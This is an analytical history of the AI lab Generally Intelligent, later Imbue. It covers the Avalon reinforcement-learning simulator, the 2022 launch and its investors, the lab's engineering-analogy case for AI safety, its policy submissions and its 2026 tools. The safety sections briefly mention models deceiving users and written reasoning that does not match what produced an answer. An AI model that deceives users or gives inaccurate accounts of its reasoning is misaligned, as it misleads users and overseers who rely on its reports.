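In 2023 Qiu drew two lessons from Avalon. One was that reinforcement learning did not work at all without a curriculum, meaning a graded series of worlds that starts with easy ones. Qiu's explanation was that agents succeed more often in easier worlds and so get more signal to learn from. Avalon's curriculum makes a task slightly harder each time the agent eats all the food in a world and slightly easier each time it fails. For IMPALA, each change was 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, so an agent needed at least 200 more successes than failures to reach the hardest worlds. The column of zeros in the table strongly supports the need for a curriculum, although Albrecht and colleagues report that comparison only for IMPALA.

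Qiu's other lesson was that pure reinforcement learning is not "a good vehicle for planning and reasoning". She said agents could learn to climb hand over hand or work complicated doors, but could do nothing at a higher level. The low scores on the combined tasks fit this, but unreliable basic skills would explain them more simply. IMPALA's average on the basic tasks was about a quarter of the human score. If an agent gets past each obstacle a quarter of the time, it will get past three in a row about 1.6% of the time, even if it plans well. IMPALA scored 1.2 on "navigate", which puts up to four obstacles between the agent and the food. Qiu herself said that the agents did not perform even the lower-level skills consistently. The agents were unreliable on Avalon, and it is hard to tell from these scores whether they were also bad at planning.

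Qiu's other reason for changing direction, apart from the scores, was that she wanted to inspect an agent's reasoning and correct it midway. Users cannot see why an agent trained entirely by reinforcement learning acted as it did. She accepted that such agents might work one day and be fairly general, but thought people would not want them. The lab was also impressed by SayCan, a project in which robots reasoned about their tasks in ordinary language. Qiu credited it to Chelsea Finn, a friend of the founders at Stanford, and said it led the lab to start "experimenting very seriously with reasoning".

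Imbue's *Avalon* (2022), a project page that the company has since updated, gives the same account of the move towards explicit reasoning. The company turned to agents that work in text-based settings such as code editors and browsers, and expected to add few major features to Avalon. It had released the simulator, the human recordings and its versions of the algorithms for anyone to use, but it is unclear how much other researchers have used them.

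Reinforcement learning has since become one of the main ways to train language models to reason. OpenAI's o1, in 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, in early 2025, were early examples. The model writes out its reasoning, and training rewards it if the final answer is right. This reward is as sparse as food in Avalon, but a language model has already learned from a huge amount of text, so it gets some answers right from the start. That fits Qiu's point about signal. It also means her doubts about planning hold, at most, for agents trained from scratch.

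Language models can now control simulated bodies too. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), general-purpose models operated a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model had five practice attempts per task, then was tested in new rooms and lighting with only the notes and code it had written. Playground, which sells evaluations of robot-control systems, reports in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) that language models hold the top two places in its index of robot skill, ahead of systems built specifically to control robots, but that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

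That ranking supports the lab's bet that a system which reasons in language can direct a body through a physical task. It does not show that reinforcement learning was the wrong tool, because developers now use it to train language models. It also does not show that language is enough to control movement. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints directly, and did much better when they supervised a controller that could already move the robot.

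## The public launch of October 2022

Generally Intelligent launched in October 2022 by releasing Avalon and publishing a statement of what it planned to build. Its goal was "generally capable AI agents with human-like intelligence" that could solve problems in the real world. Imbue last updated its copy of the statement in June 2026, but at least the goal predates that update, since the hosts of Latent Space quoted it in 2023.

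### The plan

Generally Intelligent argued that the AI models of 2022 lacked several elements of human intelligence. They struggled to learn from others, to extrapolate safely, and to keep learning from small amounts of data. A person can usually learn a card game in a few rounds and still remember the rules a week later, whereas a model normally stops learning when its training ends. The company thought these gaps were obstacles to building general systems that people could use safely.

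The company defined intelligence as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", a definition already common in the field. Because this definition covers only what a system achieves, a program could meet it while working nothing like a person. "Human-like" was therefore an extra requirement, which the company hoped to meet by studying the fundamentals of human intelligence. It planned to give agents simple tasks, such as Avalon's climbing and throwing, and add harder ones as they improved. At the launch it was already testing tasks in which an agent follows instructions in language or learns something new during its lifetime.

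The company also planned to train many different architectures, or designs for how the parts of an agent's neural network fit together. If two agents differ in one part and only one of them learns to climb, that part is probably the reason. A lab that spends its whole budget on one large model cannot make this comparison. But if a hundred agents share a budget, each gets a hundredth of the computing power, and what works in a small, short run may not work in a large one. The lab had already met this problem with BYOL, when a poorly tuned run made a method look less effective than it could be.

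The company called itself primarily a research organisation. It ultimately wanted to deploy human-level systems that could do many economically useful tasks, but said its investors understood there were no "medium-term commercialization milestones".

### The money and the people behind it

The backers had already put in over $20 million. They had also promised more than $100 million for later, through what Generally Intelligent called "a combination of options and technical milestones", but that money was not certain to arrive. An option normally gives an investor the right, but not the duty, to put in more money later on agreed terms. An investor with an option to buy shares at $10 each, for example, would let it lapse if they were worth only $5. Money tied to a technical milestone arrives only if the lab reaches the agreed result.

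The company did not publish the terms or say how the $100 million was split between the two. The investors had given up sales targets for a while, but whatever the split, they would provide most of the money only if the research went well.

The $20 million was still plenty for a small lab. A later version of the company's website, still under the name Generally Intelligent, lists 13 people. If each cost $300,000 a year, the money would have covered them for about five years, not counting computers. It would have covered only a small part of the cost of training a very large model.

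The launch post names four investors and two advisers:

| Person | Position | Known tie before the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Jed McCaleb, investor | Founder of the Astera Institute, a science nonprofit | Met the founders at a party; regular visitor to The Archive |
| Tom Brown, investor | Lead author of the GPT-3 paper | The founders' housemate |
| Drew Houston, investor | Chief executive of Dropbox | Qiu's former boss; invested in Sourceress |
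| Jonas Schneider, investor | Former robotics lead at OpenAI | None known |
| Tim Hanson, adviser | Co-founder of Neuralink, which makes brain implants | None known |
| Celeste Kidd, adviser | Psychology professor at Berkeley | None known |

McCaleb, who made a fortune in cryptocurrency, invested the most, according to Konrad and Cai's 2023 Forbes profile. Greg Brockman, who left the payments company Stripe around that time to help found OpenAI, hosted the party. Schneider may also have had an earlier tie, since a group of OpenAI researchers had backed Sourceress, but reports of that round do not name them. Some press reports of the launch described Hanson as a staff member, but the company's own post and current website list Hanson only as an adviser.

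At least three of the four named investors therefore knew the founders well, so their money, as with Sourceress, is weaker evidence that outsiders believed in the plan. Brown had led the work on GPT-3 and was well placed to judge an AI lab, which makes that investment more informative than the others, though its size is not public. Houston had not expected a former employee to go from recruiting software to AI research, and told Forbes in 2023 that the move had at first looked like a "science project".

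### The argument from bridges

The company's case for safety rested on a comparison with older kinds of engineering. It gave the short version in the launch post and a fuller one in Imbue's *Our approach to safety*. The argument has three steps:

1. Engineers make complicated systems safe by understanding the principles behind every part, as they do with bridges, planes, chemical plants and nuclear reactors.
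2. Nobody has a strong theory of how deep learning works.
3. Basic research into deep learning will therefore help engineers build safe AI.

The comparison with bridges is weaker than it looks, because people built bridges for centuries before anyone could calculate the forces in them. Builders copied what had worked before and used plenty of stone, and some Roman bridges still stand. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that technology has often come before its theory. Steam engines helped motivate thermodynamics, and inventors developed aeroplanes partly by trial and error before aerodynamic theory improved them. Jamie Simon, the paper's lead author, still works at Imbue.

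These examples show that people can build useful machines without a theory, but not that they can build safe ones. Hoogland (2025) uses the same history in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* to argue that engineers needed a science of steam engines to prevent disasters. But the science alone did not prevent them. Physicists had set out the main laws of thermodynamics by the 1850s, and a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, still killed 58 people in 1905. The state then set rules for how manufacturers had to build boilers. Imbue later took a broader view, writing in *Our submission to the NTIA's AI accountability RFC*, which it sent to the US government agency in June 2023, that safety requires both an understanding of the principles and many layers of failsafes.

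The claim that deep learning lacks a theory has held up well. Three and a half years after the launch, Simon and Kunin's team, who work on such a theory, wrote that researchers still find their training methods largely by trial and error and that theory plays little part in daily practice. They attribute this to complexity, because a researcher can record every weight and every change during training but cannot easily work out what they will all do together.

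They also argue that a theory is emerging, and two of their examples are already in use. Scaling laws describe how a model's error falls as its size, data and computing power grow, which helps a lab decide how to divide its budget. Other research lets engineers choose settings on a small model and transfer them to a large one. For a common training method, one rule is to divide the learning rate by eight in most layers when the network's layers are made eight times as wide. Without the rule, the lab would have to train the large model several times to find the right rate.

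Both results save money and make models better, but neither shows whether a model will deceive its users. This is the main difficulty in using the theory to make models safe. The theory that Simon and colleagues describe mostly predicts coarse totals and averages, and favours accurate predictions of the typical case over guarantees about the worst one. If it correctly predicts that an agent will fail at one task in 1,000, an engineer can expect about 1,000 failures in a million tasks, but also needs to know whether they will be spelling mistakes or deleted databases.

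Simon's team suggest that theory could help in two ways. Governments find it hard to regulate a technology that nobody can describe clearly, and a theory could identify what they should measure. It could also support mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a trained model do. The team compare that field to biology and their own to physics. Both suggestions are plausible, though they concern what a mature theory might do.

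The same knowledge also helps people build more powerful systems. Generally Intelligent wrote in its launch post that its theoretical research allowed it to create agents more effectively. The argument is a good reason to fund research on how networks learn, but it gives little reason to expect this company's agents to be safe, because the company planned to build them while still looking for the theory.

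### What the company told effective altruists

On launch day the company also posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do as much good as they can, many of whom worry about dangerous AI. Generally Intelligent described itself there as a lab focused on understanding deep learning better, and praised the work of Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks at Anthropic. It called Avalon a safe setting "not intended to transfer capabilities to the real world". It hoped that university labs with few computers could use it for basic research "without really changing the capabilities frontier", that is, without making the most advanced AI more powerful.

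The Forum post seems to conflict with the launch post, in which the company said it wanted agents that solve real problems and presented Avalon as an example of its approach. The two are consistent if the Forum post was about the trained agents themselves. An agent trained to climb cliffs with virtual hands cannot do much outside the game, but what the researchers learn from training it can be useful elsewhere. Partly because of the results from Avalon, the lab decided to build agents that reason in language and were meant for real work.

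Avalon was safe in the sense that its agents could not hurt anyone, but it was also part of the effort to make AI more capable. The claim about the frontier is more reasonable for the university labs, which had too little computing power to compete with the largest companies, though a small experiment can also produce an idea that a large lab then uses. The Forum post is accurate on a narrow reading, but it makes the company's main aim of building powerful agents much less clear than the launch post does. It drew no comments, so nobody there asked about the difference.

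### The promised work on safety and governance

The Forum post promised much more about safety "over the next few months", and the launch post promised work on frameworks for governing AI. The safety page, which takes about two minutes to read, contains the argument about engineering and one design principle, that agents should be "interpretable by construction", so that researchers can see the agents' goals, plans and expected side effects. It ends with another promise to share more in the coming months. Imbue was still developing its own approach when it opened Perspectives, a section of its website for writing on AI safety and policy.

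The June 2023 submission is much more substantial. Imbue asked the government to make developers prove their systems are safe before release, to let outsiders test the more powerful ones, and to shut down those that break the rules. It opposed, at least at that stage, licences for AI systems and a new federal AI agency, because both would favour established companies. It also warned against letting self-interested companies shape the rules. That warning applies to Imbue too, since a small company developing its own models would have found licences especially costly.

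It also set a stricter standard of proof than anything in the launch post. If deep learning has no strong theory, as the company maintained, it is hard to see how a developer could prove that a powerful system is safe. Imbue did not explain what would count as proof.

By September 2023 Imbue had given a clearer account of its safety work. It said it was designing agents to reason in ordinary language and follow only their users' goals, looking for the laws of deep learning, and making tools to help policymakers turn proposals into policy. Written reasoning is easier to check than a list of numbers, but a model's explanation does not always match what produced its answer. An agent that follows only its user's goals also does not protect against a user who wants to do harm, a danger Imbue had raised in its submission.

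Boulos (2025), in *A Healthy Ecosystem for AI Agents*, announced that Imbue had also joined Anthropic, Intuit and four other companies in a group that aims to shape policy on AI agents. Imbue kept its promise on governance mainly through this kind of advocacy. In 2023 it was also drafting safety principles to share with other developers, but it is unclear whether it published them.

### A new name and $200 million

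In September 2023 the company renamed itself Imbue and announced its $200 million Series B. McCaleb's Astera Institute led the round, and the other investors included the chipmaker Nvidia, Kyle Vogt of the self-driving car company Cruise, and Simon Last of the software company Notion. Konrad and Cai describe the round as all cash. It came to roughly $10 million for each of Imbue's approximately 20 employees. It is unclear whether the new money replaced the $100 million of conditional funding from 2022 or included part of it.

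Several prominent investors told Forbes anonymously that they doubted the team had the credentials to run a serious AI lab. The founders replied that some employees had academic backgrounds in AI research, neuroscience and plasma physics, and that this breadth was a strength. Another investor, who knew them, attributed the doubts to venture capitalists' habit of collecting founders like "baseball cards" from a few prestigious places. This investor apparently still wondered how Imbue's commercial agents would stand out from those of richer labs.

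The lab's record gave some support to both sides of the argument over its credentials. Its BYOL experiment had drawn a serious response from DeepMind, and it had built a fast simulator, but DeepMind had also shown that the lab's explanation of BYOL was wrong. The commercial doubt was harder to answer. Threshold was the only traditional venture firm among the shareholders. The founders said they had deliberately avoided formal meetings with such firms because the work might take years to become a product, and that a nonprofit could be more patient. McCaleb, who had seen a demonstration that the founders would not show to the public, still wanted "venture-style" returns in the long run.

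Imbue said in its announcement that its goal "remains the same", but its methods had changed considerably. It was now training language models with more than 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. It had access to about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which the founders compared to the computing power OpenAI had used for GPT-4. This change had begun before the company took its new name. The later version of the Generally Intelligent website already described training both large models and many smaller designs, and said the company wanted agents that could use a browser or a code editor.

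Imbue's first agents mostly wrote code for its own engineers, and the company did not intend to sell them. When the Latent Space hosts asked Qiu in 2023 which agent was most successful, she answered, "The agents don't work." Only agents that did very small jobs, such as changing the colour of a button, were useful.

### Imbue in 2026

The company released its first product, Sculptor, a workspace in which programmers run several coding agents at once, in October 2025. In an account of that period, evidently by Albrecht, Imbue says that new models and products kept overtaking its ideas, and that the staff asked themselves, "Will we ever ship a product?" After the release, some people continued to use Sculptor every week, but the founders felt that feature lists and performance targets had turned Imbue into an ordinary startup. At the beginning of 2026 they told employees to propose and run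 their own smaller, open projects.

*Beyond the Prototype* (2025), AI Engineer's page for a conference talk, includes several of the resulting tools in its description of the company. Blueprint helps programmers plan work for an agent, Latchkey handles an agent's passwords and other credentials, mngr runs many coding agents in parallel, and Vet looks for their mistakes. These tools help people use and check agents, whereas at launch the company planned to create a new kind of agent with human-like intelligence.

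Imbue now describes its purpose in terms of power. At an event in April 2026, Qiu said that the company wanted to "make tech serve humans" and that people should own agents that act only in their interests. In the same remarks, which Imbue published, she blamed monopolies for technology that exploits its users. Albrecht wrote in a 2026 account that increasing human agency, meaning people's control over their own lives, was "the whole reason" for starting the company. The launch post mentions empowering people, but it has much more about intelligence and how to build it. The founders cared about human agency early on, and Albrecht was talking in 2021 about AI that helps people with their work, but his 2026 account gives the subject more prominence than they gave it at the launch.

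The belief in theory has lasted better than the plan for human-like agents. In April 2026 Imbue released an episode of Qiu's podcast in which Simon and Daniel Kunin discussed their paper. The last listed chapter, which takes up about eight of the episode's 93 minutes, is called "Theory as safety infrastructure", close to the argument the company made in 2022. Theory is now a small part of the company, though. Of the nearly 30 people listed in Imbue's *We build tools that put software under your control*, most work in engineering, and only Simon has "Research" as a job title.
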